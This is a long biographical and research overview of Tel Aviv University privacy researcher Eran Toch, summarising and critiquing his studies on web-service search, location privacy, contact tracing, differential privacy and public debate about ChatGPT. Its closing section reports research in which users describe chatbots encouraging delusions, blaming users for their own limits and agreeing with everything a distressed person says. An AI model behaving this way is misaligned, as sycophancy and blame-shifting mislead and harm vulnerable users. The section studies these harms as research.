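# Eran Toch: career, research and teaching on privacy and artificial intelligence

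## Training and career, from the Technion to Tel Aviv University

Eran Toch is an associate professor in the engineering faculty of Tel Aviv University, where he runs a laboratory that studies how people manage their privacy and safety when they use digital systems, including artificial intelligence. He finished his doctorate in 2008 at the Technion, Israel's institute of technology in Haifa, where he researched ways to search for software components. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he began researching privacy through studies of people who shared their location with friends. He joined Tel Aviv University in 2010.

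Tel Aviv University lists four research fields for Toch. The broadest is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how to design those systems for them. His topics in this field include mobile computing and interruptions, such as phone alerts that arrive in the middle of a task. Usable privacy and security is research on whether people can understand and operate the tools meant to protect their data and devices. For example, a setting that controls which apps can see a phone's location does not help an owner who cannot find it. Privacy engineering covers methods for building systems that protect personal data and for testing whether they do. Human-AI interaction is the study of how people understand and control systems that use machine learning, and how those systems affect them. *About Eran*, the biography on Toch's website, does not list human-computer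 interaction separately, but the other fields all draw on it.

### Doctoral work on finding web services

The Technion lists Toch's doctoral thesis, *Approximate Service Retrieval*, under 2008, with Dov Dori and Iris Reinhartz-Berger as advisers. Avigdor Gal, another Technion professor, co-wrote several of Toch's papers from this period but did not supervise the thesis. Toch also taught a course at the Technion on the analysis and specification of information systems from 2004 to 2008.

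The thesis is about web services, which are programs that other software can call over the internet. One service might turn a street address into map coordinates, and another might take coordinates and return the nearest hospital. A programmer can build a new application by chaining such services together instead of writing everything from scratch, if she can find them. In the mid-2000s, industry relied mostly on keyword search in registries, which missed many suitable services because the standard descriptions contained very little information.

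Researchers on the "semantic web" addressed this by tagging each input and output of a service with a concept from an ontology, a formal description of how the concepts in a subject are related. An ontology might specify, for instance, that a hospital is a kind of medical center. Most of these researchers wanted software to plan and assemble whole chains of services by logical inference, without human involvement, an approach that tolerates almost no inexact matches.

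*A Semantic Approach to Approximate Service Retrieval*, a 2007 journal article by Toch, Gal, Reinhartz-Berger and Dori, instead describes a search engine designed for a human programmer. She can use a service that only partly matches her request and write the missing code by hand, so she needs the results that require the least extra work listed first. She still types keywords, but the engine translates each one into a concept and looks for services tagged with that concept or with its neighbours in the ontology.

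To do this, the engine scores how close two concepts are. A concept scores 1 against itself or an exact equivalent and 0 against anything unrelated. For other pairs, the score depends on the kind of relation and the number of steps between the concepts in the ontology. If the starting concept is "hospital", the score falls with the logarithm of the distance for a broader concept such as "medical center", but with the distance itself for a narrower one such as "regional hospital", so it falls faster for narrower concepts. The formula also treats concepts low in the hierarchy as closer together than concepts near the top, on the reasoning that two kinds of hospital have more in common than two kinds of organization.

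The engine also joins services into a graph. It draws an arrow wherever the output of one service fits the input of another, and gives each arrow a certainty from 0 to 1. In the article's running example, the manager of an emergency healthcare center searches for a service that takes an address and returns a hospital. No single service does this. "Find Position" takes an address and returns coordinates, which matches the first half of the query with certainty 1. "Find Nearest Medical Center" takes coordinates and returns a medical center, which matches the second half with certainty 0.85, because a medical center is close to a hospital but not identical to one. The engine ranks the two-step chain first, at 0.93. It then lists each service alone, multiplying its certainty by the share of the full chain that it covers: 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 for the first, and 1/2 × 0.85, or about 0.43, for the second.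 The results show the manager which services already exist and how much would still have to be written.

Searching every possible chain of services while the user waits takes too long, and storing every chain in advance makes the index grow exponentially. Toch and his co-authors grouped services with related meanings into clusters, such as emergency or insurance operations, and stored links between clusters in place of most links between single services.

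They built the engine under the name OPOSSUM and compared it with an existing search tool, OWLS-MX, on a benchmark of more than 550 annotated services. OPOSSUM matched OWLS-MX in precision, the share of returned results that are relevant, and in recall, the share of relevant services that the search returns. It was also much faster, taking between 15 and 40 milliseconds on seven test queries, while OWLS-MX took between 1,364 and 1,782. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 500 services to 3,000, OPOSSUM's average response time rose from 15 milliseconds to about 35. The 2,500 additional services were simulated to resemble the originals, so this result is good evidence about speed but doesn't show whether the answers would stay relevant in a larger and messier collection.

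Toch's thesis, *Approximate Service Retrieval* (2008), drew on experiments with human subjects to examine what people consider similar, which the earlier tests had not done. People judged similarity more broadly than logic-based search does, taking into account how services relate to one another and whether the concepts involved have similar sets of instances. The thesis also reported better recall than the leading systems at equal precision, a stronger result than the parity reported in the 2007 article. It added a tool called Liquid-Interface, which turned search results into a working web page so that a user could try out an approximate chain as a prototype. Toch, Reinhartz-Berger and Dori published a user study on the same subject in 2011, after Toch had left the field. He uses the same method in his privacy research, where he checks a formal model of what people want against what they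 do.

### Location sharing at Carnegie Mellon

Toch was a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon from 1 August 2008 to 1 August 2010, according to Tel Aviv University. His collaborators there included Norman Sadeh, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong, who all worked on privacy and mobile computing, and Justin Cranshaw, then a doctoral student. The group studied its own location-sharing application, Locaccino, which let users ask where their friends were and set rules for who could see their own location, at what times and in which places.

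Two papers came out of this work in 2010. They sit back to back in the proceedings of that year's UbiComp, the main conference on ubiquitous computing, in the publication list of Tel Aviv University's *פרופ' ערן טוך*, his Hebrew-language profile. Both rely on a measure called location entropy, which captures how varied the visitors to a place are. For a given place, let p be one visitor's share of all recorded visits. The entropy is

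H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over all visitors. If four people visit a place equally often, each has a share of 1/4. The logarithm of 1/4 to base 2 is −2, so each visitor contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, and the total is 2 bits. If only one person ever goes there, p is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy is 0. Eight equally frequent visitors give 3 bits. The measure also picks up lopsided use, which a plain count of heads would miss. A place with four visitors, one of whom makes 70 percent of the visits while the others make 10 percent each, has an entropy of about 1.36 bits. A private home will usually score low and a campus café high.

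*Empirical models of privacy in location sharing*, by Toch, Cranshaw, Cranor, Hong, Sadeh and four others, describes a four-week field study in which 28 participants used Locaccino to share their locations with 373 acquaintances. Participants appeared more comfortable sharing their presence at places with high entropy, meaning those that a large and diverse set of people visited. Participants who went to a wider range of places received more requests for their location and, over time, developed more elaborate privacy rules, with more restrictions by time and place.

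The study had only 28 participants and showed only a correlation between entropy and comfort. Places with many different visitors also tend to be public and unremarkable, so participants may have been responding to that rather than to the mix of visitors. The difference may not matter much to a designer, because a system can compute entropy from location records without asking anyone to label a place as home or clinic, and could use it to suggest cautious default settings where entropy is low. But calculating entropy requires collecting many people's movements, and the result reflects only visitors who carry the tracking software, so a crowded bar with a single Locaccino user would score 0.

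Cranshaw led the other paper, *Bridging the gap between physical location and online social networks*, with Toch, Hong, Sadeh and Aniket Kittur. The researchers used the location traces of 489 users of a location-sharing social network to predict which pairs were friends on it. Counting how often two people are in the same place at the same time can mislead, because two strangers may pass through the same lecture building every day. An evening together in a low-entropy place, such as somebody's flat, is much better evidence of friendship. A model that included such features of places predicted friendship significantly better than models based only on shared presence, such as the number of encounters. Users who frequented high-entropy places also tended to have more ties in the network.

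The two results suggest that people's instincts about privacy are sound, since they seem relaxed about being seen in busy places and guarded about quiet ones, where location data reveals the most about their relationships. But location data can also expose a friendship that neither person has declared. *Who's your best friend?*, a 2011 paper by Toch, Sadeh and others, then addressed targeted privacy attacks in location-sharing networks.

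### Tel Aviv and Cornell Tech

Toch joined Tel Aviv University's industrial engineering department in 2010, according to *Prof. Eran Toch*, a profile on the university's cyber research site. He continued his American collaborations for some years, and a survey of personalization and privacy that he wrote with Cranor and Yang Wang appeared in 2012. During this time he also built the laboratory where he has done most of his work since.

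From 15 August 2018 to 15 August 2019 Toch was a visiting associate professor at Cornell University, based at Cornell Tech, its graduate campus on Roosevelt Island in New York, where he also taught a data science course. The Interacting with Technology Lab, his group in Tel Aviv, announced that he would speak in the campus's Digital Life seminar on 20 September 2018. The seminar's host, the Digital Life Initiative (2020), a Cornell Tech programme on the ethics and politics of digital technology, put "DLI '18-19" after his name in its September 2020 newsletter, as it did for its other affiliates. The newsletter gives him no title, so his exact standing in the programme is unclear. The year also led to joint work. According to the newsletter, Toch had teamed up with Jake Goldenfein and Sebastian Benthall, both from the programme, and Daniel Griffin of the University of California, Berkeley,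 to study how central Google Scholar had become to academic search and to the measurement of scholars' output.

After his return, Toch was in charge of Tel Aviv University's undergraduate programme in industrial engineering and management, according to *Dr. Eran Toch*, an undated page from the university's data science center written when his Cornell visit was still recent. He later became the elected head of the School of Industrial and Intelligent Systems Engineering.

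Toch no longer holds that position, though some online profiles suggest that he does. He writes on his own site that he was head "recently", but gives no dates. In November 2026, Tel Aviv University's Hebrew profile listed the headship among his former posts, while its English profile, *Prof. Eran Toch*, still listed him as head of the Industrial Engineering Department. The Hebrew profile is more trustworthy on this point because its publication list runs into 2026, while the English one stops at 2023. Columbia University also introduced him as head of the school when it announced his talk there on differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person. That biography presumably dates from his term.

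### Professional service

Much of Toch's professional service has gone into organizing the field of human-computer interaction in Israel. In 2011 he founded IsraHCI, the country's first conference on the subject, and he chaired it in 2011, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2024. He also founded the Israeli chapter of SIGCHI and has chaired the chapter since 2012. SIGCHI is the special interest group for human-computer interaction within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the international society of computer scientists.

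Abroad, he has worked mostly as a reviewer and editor. He was an associate editor of *Frontiers of Human-Computer Interaction* from 2014 to 2018 and, from 2016 to at least 2023, of the ACM journal on interactive, mobile, wearable and ubiquitous technologies, which now publishes UbiComp's papers. He has served on the programme committee of SOUPS, the symposium on usable privacy and security. He served every year from 2019 to 2024 on the committee of CHI, SIGCHI's annual conference and the largest in the field. For the 2025 and 2026 conferences he became co-chair of its subcommittee for security and privacy, which oversees the review of papers in that area. He also sat on the Israeli government's advisory council on privacy from 2015 until he resigned in 2023.

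## The Tel Aviv laboratory and its studies of privacy

Toch's research group has two names. Its website still uses Interacting with Technology Lab, or IWiT Lab, the group's name for most of its history. Toch's Hebrew profile at Tel Aviv University lists him as head of the CIP lab, short for Community, Intelligence, and Privacy. Both names were in use in November 2026. An undated page of the university's data science center lists Toch as co-director of IWiT but does not name the other director. The lab's staff list and the Hebrew profile show him as the only head, so he probably no longer shares the role.

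Two of his doctoral students have graduated, and both appear in the studies below. Oshrat Ayalon completed a thesis on user-centered privacy by design in 2021, and Tamir Mendel completed one in 2022 on how communities can help older adults stay safe online. IWiT Lab's *People* page lists Ayalon as a postdoctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute and Mendel as one at New York University. Ayalon may have since moved to the University of Haifa, whose research portal lists one of her papers with Toch. Eilat Lev Ari finished a master's degree in 2023 with a thesis on product managers.

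According to the same page, doctoral candidates Michael Khavkin and Danielle Movsowitz Davidow both work on differential privacy. Khavkin studies its human side, and Movsowitz Davidow studies how to verify that a system applies it properly. Maayan Cohen led two studies of how people discuss ChatGPT on social media. The page does not list Cohen, but does list Maayan Roichman, a former postdoctoral researcher who worked on society's reaction to generative AI. They may be the same person.

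Most of Toch's long-term collaborators work in other fields. Michael Birnhack, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, and Irit Hadar, an information systems researcher at the University of Haifa, wrote a 2014 article with him on how differently lawyers and engineers think about privacy. Tali Hatuka, who works in urban studies, has written with him about smartphones and behaviour in public spaces. Hoffman (2018), in a *Jerusalem Post* article produced with the university, described a survey of more than 500 Tel Aviv residents by Toch, Hatuka, Birnhack and another legal scholar. The survey found less awareness of privacy risks in the north and south of the city. Irad Ben-Gal contributes data analysis, including a method for generating artificial location histories that researchers can use in place of real ones. David Lo and Debin Gao contribute expertise in software and mobile security.

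In each of the four studies below, the researchers examine what people do with an existing or proposed way to protect users, and how employers, governments or friends affect that behavior. All four make claims about influence, but only the last is an experiment.

### Software developers and privacy by design

Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a system from the start of its development. For example, a shopping site might never ask for customers' dates of birth, so it would not have to protect them. Regulators in the United States and Europe took up the idea in the early 2010s. Because this approach leaves much of the work to software developers, Hadar, Hasson and colleagues, including Ayalon, Birnhack and Toch, examined whether developers understood privacy well enough to do it in *Privacy by designers* (2017).

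Between March 2013 and February 2014, Tomer Hasson interviewed 27 developers, most of whom the team found through LinkedIn. All designed software systems, mainly for large businesses, telecom companies and healthcare, and they averaged 12 years of experience. The researchers compared the developers' definitions of privacy with the fair information practice principles, rules that underlie privacy law in the United States and Europe. Under these rules, an organization should tell people what it collects, ask for their consent, collect no more than it needs and use the data only for the stated purpose. It should also let people see and correct their records, keep the data confidential and protect it from attackers.

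Most of the developers defined privacy in terms of passwords, hackers and leaks, and had trouble saying how it differed from security. About half mentioned limits on the purpose of data use, and a few mentioned consent. Telling people about data collection, giving them access to their data and collecting less of it came up once each. Nobody mentioned the right to correct a record. Treating privacy as security leaves a serious gap, since a company can encrypt all its data and still collect far more than it needs.

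The developers' experience was similarly narrow. Eleven could not describe any privacy solution they had worked on. The other 16 gave one example each. Six were ordinary security measures, and seven were rules or settings that depend on the operator's good behaviour, such as control over who may open a file. Only three changed the structure of the system so that even its operator could not misuse the data, which is the purest form of privacy by design. When the interviewer asked whose job privacy was, 17 said it was not theirs, six accepted responsibility and four gave no clear answer.

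Hadar and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call organizational privacy climate, employees' shared sense of what behaviour the company rewards and expects. Ten participants described a climate that supported privacy, with clear procedures and in some cases training or a designated privacy officer. The other 17 felt they had to go along with practices that ignored privacy, sometimes against the company's written policy. One developer, asked whether he ever questioned the legality of collecting some data, said he did, but "once I'm told to leave it, I go along with the organization."

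Interviews like these are a good way to learn how people think, but they can't establish that the workplace causes the behaviour. Developers who care about privacy may seek out employers who do too, and those who neglect it have a reason to blame their employers. Social cognitive theory, which the researchers used to organize their findings, itself assumes that people and their surroundings shape each other. The team relied on the developers' own accounts, from a small sample that does not represent the profession. Hadar and colleagues argue, plausibly, that real behaviour is probably worse than the interviews suggest, because the participants were thinking about privacy and had no deadline to meet.

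The study implies that telling developers to follow privacy by design will mostly produce more security. Developers also need to learn what else privacy involves, and their managers have to want privacy too. The interviews took place more than four years before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation made data protection by design a legal duty in 2018, so developers today may know more. But *Understanding developers' privacy and security mindsets via climate theory*, a 2021 follow-up by Hadar and others, cited recent studies that found industry practice was still consistently poor.

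### Product managers and social values

Some of the developers said they would refer a privacy problem to the system's owner or a manager. In many technology companies, the product manager decides what gets built, chooses which features come first and coordinates the development team. In *Strategies of Product Managers*, Lev Ari, Roichman and Toch (2024) asked how product managers handle conflicts between business goals and social values, such as users' well-being.

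Lev Ari and colleagues interviewed 20 product managers and surveyed another 81, all in Israel. From the interviews they identified four strategies for balancing business goals, user satisfaction and ethics, and they used the survey to check how common these were across the industry. They found what they call soft resistance, in which managers use their discretion to resist a decision without openly opposing it. One tactic is to interpret data in line with their own values. For example, a manager who thinks a feature is bad for users might read an ambiguous test result as a reason to drop it. The researchers also found that managers' wish to keep an ethical reputation in the job market can affect what they build.

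This complicates the picture from the developer interviews, where employees mostly went along with the company. Product managers have more room to act, and some say they use it. But the evidence is again self-reported, and quiet resistance on behalf of users is flattering to report. The survey can show that managers in different sectors recognize these strategies, but 81 people is a small sample for claiming that they are industry-wide. Neither part of the study compares products whose managers resisted with those whose managers did not, so the study cannot show whether soft resistance makes any difference to users.

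### Contact tracing and mass surveillance

In March 2020 Israel began using two technologies to find people who had been near a COVID-19 patient. On 16 March the government allowed the General Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency, to use a counter-terrorism system that tracks the location of every mobile phone in the country. Israelis called it "the Tool". The health ministry then texted people whom the system had placed near a patient and ordered them into quarantine. On 22 March the ministry released HaMagen ("The Shield"), a voluntary app that stored a user's movements on the phone and compared them there with a list of places patients had visited.

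In *How Mass surveillance Crowds Out Installations of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications*, Toch and Ayalon (2023) asked whether the compulsory system made people less willing to use the voluntary one. Behavioural economists have found that people sometimes do less voluntarily once an authority starts to monitor or compel them, an effect called motivational crowding out.

The researchers surveyed 519 Israelis from a commercial online panel between 4 and 7 May 2020, with quotas for gender, age and religion. Of these, 166 had the app on their phones, 45 had removed it and 308 had never installed it. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the state's phone tracking would slow the virus and protect them from it.

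People with more faith in the phone tracking were less likely to have the app. After adjustment for privacy concerns, opinions of the app and demographics, each additional point on the scale multiplied the odds of having it by 0.547 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.372 to 0.803). If 50 percent of one group had the app, about 35 percent of an otherwise similar group one point higher on the scale would have it.

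The estimate for removing the app is larger but less reliable. Each additional point multiplied the odds of removal by 8.57, with an interval from 2.8 to 25.9. Only 45 people had removed the app, and the statistical model used 26 variables to explain why. That is fewer than two removals per variable, while a common rule of thumb is about ten. Models with so few cases per variable tend to produce exaggerated estimates.

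Toch and Ayalon call the situation a natural experiment, but it lacks a comparison group because the state was tracking everyone. The survey compares people with different opinions of the tracking, so it cannot show how many would have installed the app without the tracking. The causation could also be reversed, since people who had skipped or deleted the app may then have reassured themselves that the state's tracking was enough. The government suspended the Tool on 8 June 2020 and brought it back on 1 July. Daily installation figures from before, during and after the suspension would have been a better test.

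Even if the effect is real, its cause is uncertain. Toch and Ayalon suggest several possible causes, including resentment at being distrusted, loss of autonomy, and the effort and battery power an app requires. Resentment should be strongest among people who disliked the surveillance, yet the people who avoided the app were those who believed in the surveillance. This fits better with a practical judgment that the app was redundant.

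If so, it may have been a bad calculation. Toch and Ayalon cite a report by Israel's State Comptroller, which found that 3.5 to 4.7 percent of the people quarantined because of phone tracking had caught the virus, compared with 24 percent of those quarantined by human investigators. A compulsory system that works poorly can do harm if it draws people away from a better voluntary one. But the researchers had no comparable figure for HaMagen, so they could not show that this happened in Israel.

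The survey also contains a discouraging result for privacy by design. HaMagen's designers had kept location data on the phone to protect users, while the Tool gathered it centrally for an intelligence agency. Respondents barely noticed the difference, even though they had first read a news excerpt explaining that the ministry could not see where HaMagen's users had been. About 59 percent thought HaMagen could collect sensitive information and 60 percent thought the Tool could. Levels of worry were 43 percent for HaMagen and 42 percent for the Tool.

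### Security help from friends and volunteers

Many people who can't judge a technical risk ask someone they know. Mendel and Toch (2019) found that people were more willing to help older relatives with mobile security than to help other groups. For *An Exploratory Study of Social Support Systems to Help Older Adults* (2021), Mendel, Gao, Lo and Toch interviewed 18 older adults and had them try a prototype that let them ask for such help. Some people have no relative or friend to ask, and a pool of volunteers could help them if users trusted it.

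Mendel and Toch (2023) tested this in *Social Support for Mobile Security* with Meerkat, an Android app they had developed. A user who receives a suspicious message takes a screenshot, circles the worrying part and sends it with a question to a helper, who can write back and draw on the same image. An earlier app by a team including Lo, Gao, Mendel and Toch let older adults hand the whole decision to a relative. The older adults made safer choices but did not learn anything, so Mendel and Toch designed Meerkat to encourage the helper to explain.

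The researchers recruited pairs of friends, siblings and partners, 65 people in all, and randomly made one of each pair the seeker of help and the other the helper. Over about five days, each seeker received ten simulations of phishing messages, which imitate a bank or a website to steal personal details. The app randomly sent five of the seeker's questions to their own helper and five to an anonymous "community member". The community members were other seekers' helpers, so the two kinds of helper had the same expertise on average.

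When the helper was someone close to them rather than a volunteer, seekers were about 8 percent more likely to say they would follow the advice and about 8 percent more likely to feel they had learned something. Their concern about exposing private information was 17 percent lower with close connections. But their satisfaction with the written answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of helper, and they felt they had learned something in 84 percent of all exchanges. At the end, 65 percent of seekers preferred help from a close connection alone, while 25 percent wanted access to both kinds of helper.

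The study randomly assigned who answered each question, so it supports a causal claim that the other three cannot: people trust advice more when it comes from someone they know. It does not show that the advice was better or kept anyone safer, because seekers only said what they would do if the message were real, and nobody tested what they had learned. All ten messages were fraudulent, so a helper who called everything a scam would have been right every time, and the experiment could not detect bad advice about genuine messages. Mendel and Toch also found that seekers reported learning more from longer answers, and they suggest prompting helpers to write more. But the link between length and reported learning is only a correlation, since helpers chose how much to write and may have written more when they had something useful to explain.

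The participants were aged 20 to 45, with a median age of 26. Older adults, the subject of Mendel's thesis, may be able to learn more from a helper than these participants could, but a bad helper may also harm them more.

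## Current research on AI, privacy and harm to users

Much of Toch's recent research is about artificial intelligence. In November 2026 Tel Aviv University described his group's aim as finding effective ways to manage privacy and safety in AI by combining algorithm design with studies of users. The group's papers use "safety" in an everyday sense, close to its meaning in the earlier work on phishing. They deal with harm to individual users, for example when a company learns something they wanted to keep private, a chatbot misleads them or an app tricks them into a purchase. Elsewhere in AI research, "safety" often refers to keeping very capable systems under human control.

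### Differential privacy and the decision to share data

Removing names from a dataset often fails to protect the people in it, because someone who knows a person's birth date and postcode may be able to pick out the matching record. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to what a computation reveals, enough to hide whether any one person's data went into it. Let M be a computation with some randomness in it, D and D′ two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and S any set of possible outputs. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

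Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) makes the guarantee stricter. At ε = 0, every output is equally likely with or without a given person's data, so the output reveals nothing about anyone and is useless. At ε = 0.1, an output can be about 11 percent more likely in one case than in the other, and at ε = 5 it can be about 148 times as likely.

Randomized response, a survey method older than the definition, shows how this works. A researcher asks people whether they have ever taken an illegal drug, and each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken an illegal drug therefore answers "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who has not does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

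If 30 percent of people have taken drugs, a "yes" raises the chance that a particular respondent has done so to only 56 percent. The researcher can still estimate the true share, p, because the expected share of "yes" answers is q = 1/4 + p/2, so p = 2q − 1/2. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, the estimate is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5, or 30 percent. But its standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everyone had told the truth. Matching the precision of truthful answers would take about 4.6 times as many respondents.

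Apple uses differential privacy to collect statistics about app usage, and the US Census Bureau uses it to protect people's privacy when it publishes data. But organizations choose very different values of ε, the parameter that sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, and many explain their choice only in technical documents. In *Investigating the impact of differential privacy obfuscation on users' data disclosure decisions* (2025), Michael Khavkin and Toch tested whether the strength of the guarantee affects people's willingness to share data.

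IWiT Lab's *New paper accepted to Decision Support Systems* describes two experiments on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In the first, 588 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India chose between hypothetical offers that varied in the privacy guarantee, the purpose of the data and how long the collector would keep it. This method, called conjoint analysis, infers how much each feature matters from people's choices. In the second, 146 people made real decisions about similar offers, and their pay depended on how much they disclosed.

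Money influenced people's choices most, followed by the privacy guarantee. With real payments, each one-unit improvement in the guarantee lowered the compensation people required by 8 percent, so someone who wanted $10 for their data would accept $9.20. The lab reports a 14 percent decrease for hypothetical choices. Its summary does not relate the unit to a value of ε, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. People also accepted less money in practice than their hypothetical choices implied, and their country made no significant difference.

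This seems at odds with Toch and Ayalon's contact-tracing survey, in which respondents barely noticed which system protected their location data better. One likely reason is that the experiments showed the guarantee next to a price and asked people to compare offers, while the survey's respondents had to remember a technical detail from a news excerpt. Most real consent screens offer no such comparison. Prolific's users are also used to being paid for answers, and may be more willing than others to trade away privacy. And people in the experiments responded to a description of the protection that they could not check, so a company that overstated its protection could presumably get the same discount.

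Khavkin has since studied how such decisions affect machine learning, and presented the work at the 2025 meeting of the Israeli Association for Information Systems. Stronger privacy makes each record less informative but may persuade more people to contribute. Lower payments per person would rarely be enough to make up for the noise. On a fixed budget, a collector who pays each person 8 percent less can afford about 9 percent more people, but the drug survey needed 360 percent more. A better argument for adding noise is that it may get honest answers from people who would otherwise refuse or lie. Without those answers the results can be biased, and collecting more data from everyone else doesn't fix that.

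### What privacy does to a model's explanations

When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know why. Many explanation methods score how much each piece of information contributed to the result. In *Pushing the (Decision) Boundaries* (2026), Khavkin, Toch and others examine how protecting the privacy of a model's training data affects these explanations. IWiT Lab notes in its announcement that researchers often ask how much privacy protection reduces accuracy. However, a model's explanations can change even when its accuracy does not.

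Suppose a bank's model multiplies an applicant's income score by 0.50 and their savings score by 0.45, adds the two, and rejects anyone whose total is below zero. An applicant who scores −1 on both gets −0.95, and low income is the main reason for the rejection. If noise added for privacy shifts the weights to 0.44 and 0.52, the total becomes −0.96. The bank still rejects the applicant, but the main reason is now low savings, so the advice about what to improve changes. Noise also moves the "decision boundary", the line where the total is exactly zero, so the decision itself may change for applicants near it.

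Khavkin has also worked with researchers from Yonsei University in South Korea on federated learning, in which hospitals or phones train a shared model by sending updates to it instead of their raw data. These updates can still reveal information about individuals, so developers may add noise to them. IWiT Lab lists his talk on this work as "Calibrating Differential Privacy Noise in Federated Learning Based on Explainability and Decision-Boundary Signals". The idea is to use a model's explanations and decision boundary to guide how much noise to add.

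Any such method has to account for the privacy loss from the guides, since they too depend on people's data. Training also uses the same data repeatedly, and the values of ε for each use add up. If a researcher asked the same person the drug question twice, with fresh coin flips each time, the ratio of probabilities could reach 9 instead of 3.

Other groups have found that privacy noise can damage explanations, though the extent depends on how they measure it. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) reports tests on models built from decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions. On one measure, noise changed the order of the most important features in all the models and spread importance more evenly across features. Another measure, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. On that measure, even the very strict privacy setting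 of ε = 0.01 generally made only a minor difference.

The damage can also be uneven. CERN's *The Interplay Between Explainability and Differential Privacy in Federated Healthcare* combined a standard collection of brain scans with data from a real hospital in an experiment. Noise harmed both performance and explanations much more at hospitals with unusual, varied data than at those with standardized data. Under strong privacy protection, the heat maps often failed to show which parts of a scan influenced the model. An average across hospitals could hide this problem from the doctors who most need to know about it.

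### Public debate about ChatGPT

Maayan Cohen, an anthropologist in the group, led two studies of what people wrote about ChatGPT on Twitter (now X) in the first half of 2023. Both cover the launch period, when many people were trying this kind of chatbot for the first time, so they are not a guide to opinion in 2026.

For *ChatGPT in the public eye*, Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) collected 368,359 English-language tweets posted between 13 February and 4 June 2023. They removed duplicates and tweets that nobody had engaged with, which left 178,416. They then used ChatGPT to label the subjects of about 2,000 of the most popular tweets, group those subjects into five topics, title each topic, and assign every tweet to one of the five or to "Other". The researchers compared its judgments with their own, mainly on whether a tweet was critical, and found good agreement (a kappa of 0.76,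 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They also released GPTalyze, a tool for analysing short texts in this way.

Two topics were mostly critical: "Concerns", with 28 percent of the tweets, and "Ethics", with 14 percent. The other three covered what ChatGPT could do, its uses in various industries and comparisons with other technology, and each made up 12 to 15 percent.

The Ethics tweets largely followed principles that academics had discussed for years. On fairness, one user objected that ChatGPT had advised a woman who wanted to be more feminine to wear makeup. Others complained that they couldn't see how the system reached its answers, or pointed out that when a human makes a serious mistake, there is usually someone to take to court. Cohen and colleagues also list privacy among the principles users raised, but they give example tweets only for fairness, transparency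 and accountability.

The Concerns tweets were more about what a text-generating system might do. Users reported that ChatGPT had made up references, found its writing banal, or worried that it would destroy human originality or replace people in political lobbying. Creative professionals and members of the public wrote many of the most popular tweets in this topic, while academics and media commentators were prominent in Ethics. The Ethics topic had fewer tweets, but they typically drew more engagement, 1.5 times as much in late May.

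The researchers conclude that academic work on AI ethics shaped public understanding of ChatGPT, and that users then extended the discussion to problems specific to generative AI. The first claim has weaker support. Academics wrote many of the popular Ethics tweets, but the analysis of authorship covered only the 50 most popular tweets in each topic, and well-known academics may attract attention whatever they write about. People can also notice sexist advice without having read research on bias.

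The study is less reliable as a measure of how critical the public was. Cohen and colleagues add the Concerns and Ethics topics together and describe about 42 percent of the tweets as apparently critical. But only 52 percent of the Concerns tweets and 42 percent of the Ethics tweets were negative in tone, so negative tweets in these topics made up about 20 percent of all the tweets. The search terms also affected the result, because the researchers searched for tweets mentioning ChatGPT or GPT-4 together with words such as "fake", "wrong", "dangerous" and "great". Only "great" and "impressed" are clearly positive among the ten examples they list.

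Some tweets in the Ethics topic accused ChatGPT of left-wing bias. One user complained that it would tell jokes about men but not about women. Cohen and Toch (2026), in *Hijacking algorithmic bias*, examined how conservatives took up the idea of algorithmic bias, which researchers had mostly used to criticize systems that disadvantage women and minorities. They studied posts from February to June 2023, combining a thematic analysis of popular posts with digital ethnography, the close observation of how people interact online. Much of their material came from users who ran "experiments", giving ChatGPT a request and posting the response as evidence.

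Many viral posts, often by academics, criticized ChatGPT on grounds of fairness and representation. Conservative users also compared how the system treated different groups, but argued that it was unfair to Donald Trump and right-wing views, according to IWiT Lab's *New paper in Information, Communication & Society*. They often used a mocking or playful tone, and some coordinated their posts. Cohen and Toch call this "discourse hijacking". They argue that liberal critics focused on how technology reinforces existing inequalities of power, while conservatives often ignored power and objected to bias against dominant groups.

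Whether "hijacking" is a fair description depends on what bias means. If it means adding to the disadvantages of groups with less power, then the conservative critics changed the subject. If it means treating similar requests differently because of the group involved, they applied the concept consistently, and the joke about women was a reasonable test. Cohen and Toch's evidence can show that the two sides used the word differently, but not which use is right or whether ChatGPT was politically biased. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a single screenshot is weak evidence for either side. A proper test would repeat many matched requests and compare the results.

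### Harmful chatbots and deceptive apps

Toch's paper with Vanessa Budde, *Beyond Manipulation* (2026), examines how users perceive harmful interactions with AI chatbots. It received an honorable mention in the short paper category at MuC 2026, a German conference on human-computer interaction. The title suggests that manipulation is only part of the subject. A developer who tests a chatbot only for manipulation could miss other things that users experience as harmful.

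Research by another group suggests what these might be. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and identified five concerns. Users wrote that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, went off topic, blamed them for its own limitations, was addictive and provided psychological support without supervision. Some of these problems can arise without any intent to influence users. For example, a chatbot may agree with everything a distressed person writes because earlier users rewarded agreement.

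Users' perceptions can reveal kinds of harm that developers have not considered, but they are a poor measure of how common harm is. People who post about a bad experience are not typical users. More importantly, some harms occur only if the user doesn't notice them. Someone who enjoys constant agreement may rate a conversation highly even though it strengthened a false belief, and another user may object to a blunt answer that helped them. Researchers would need to compare what users report with what happens to them afterwards.

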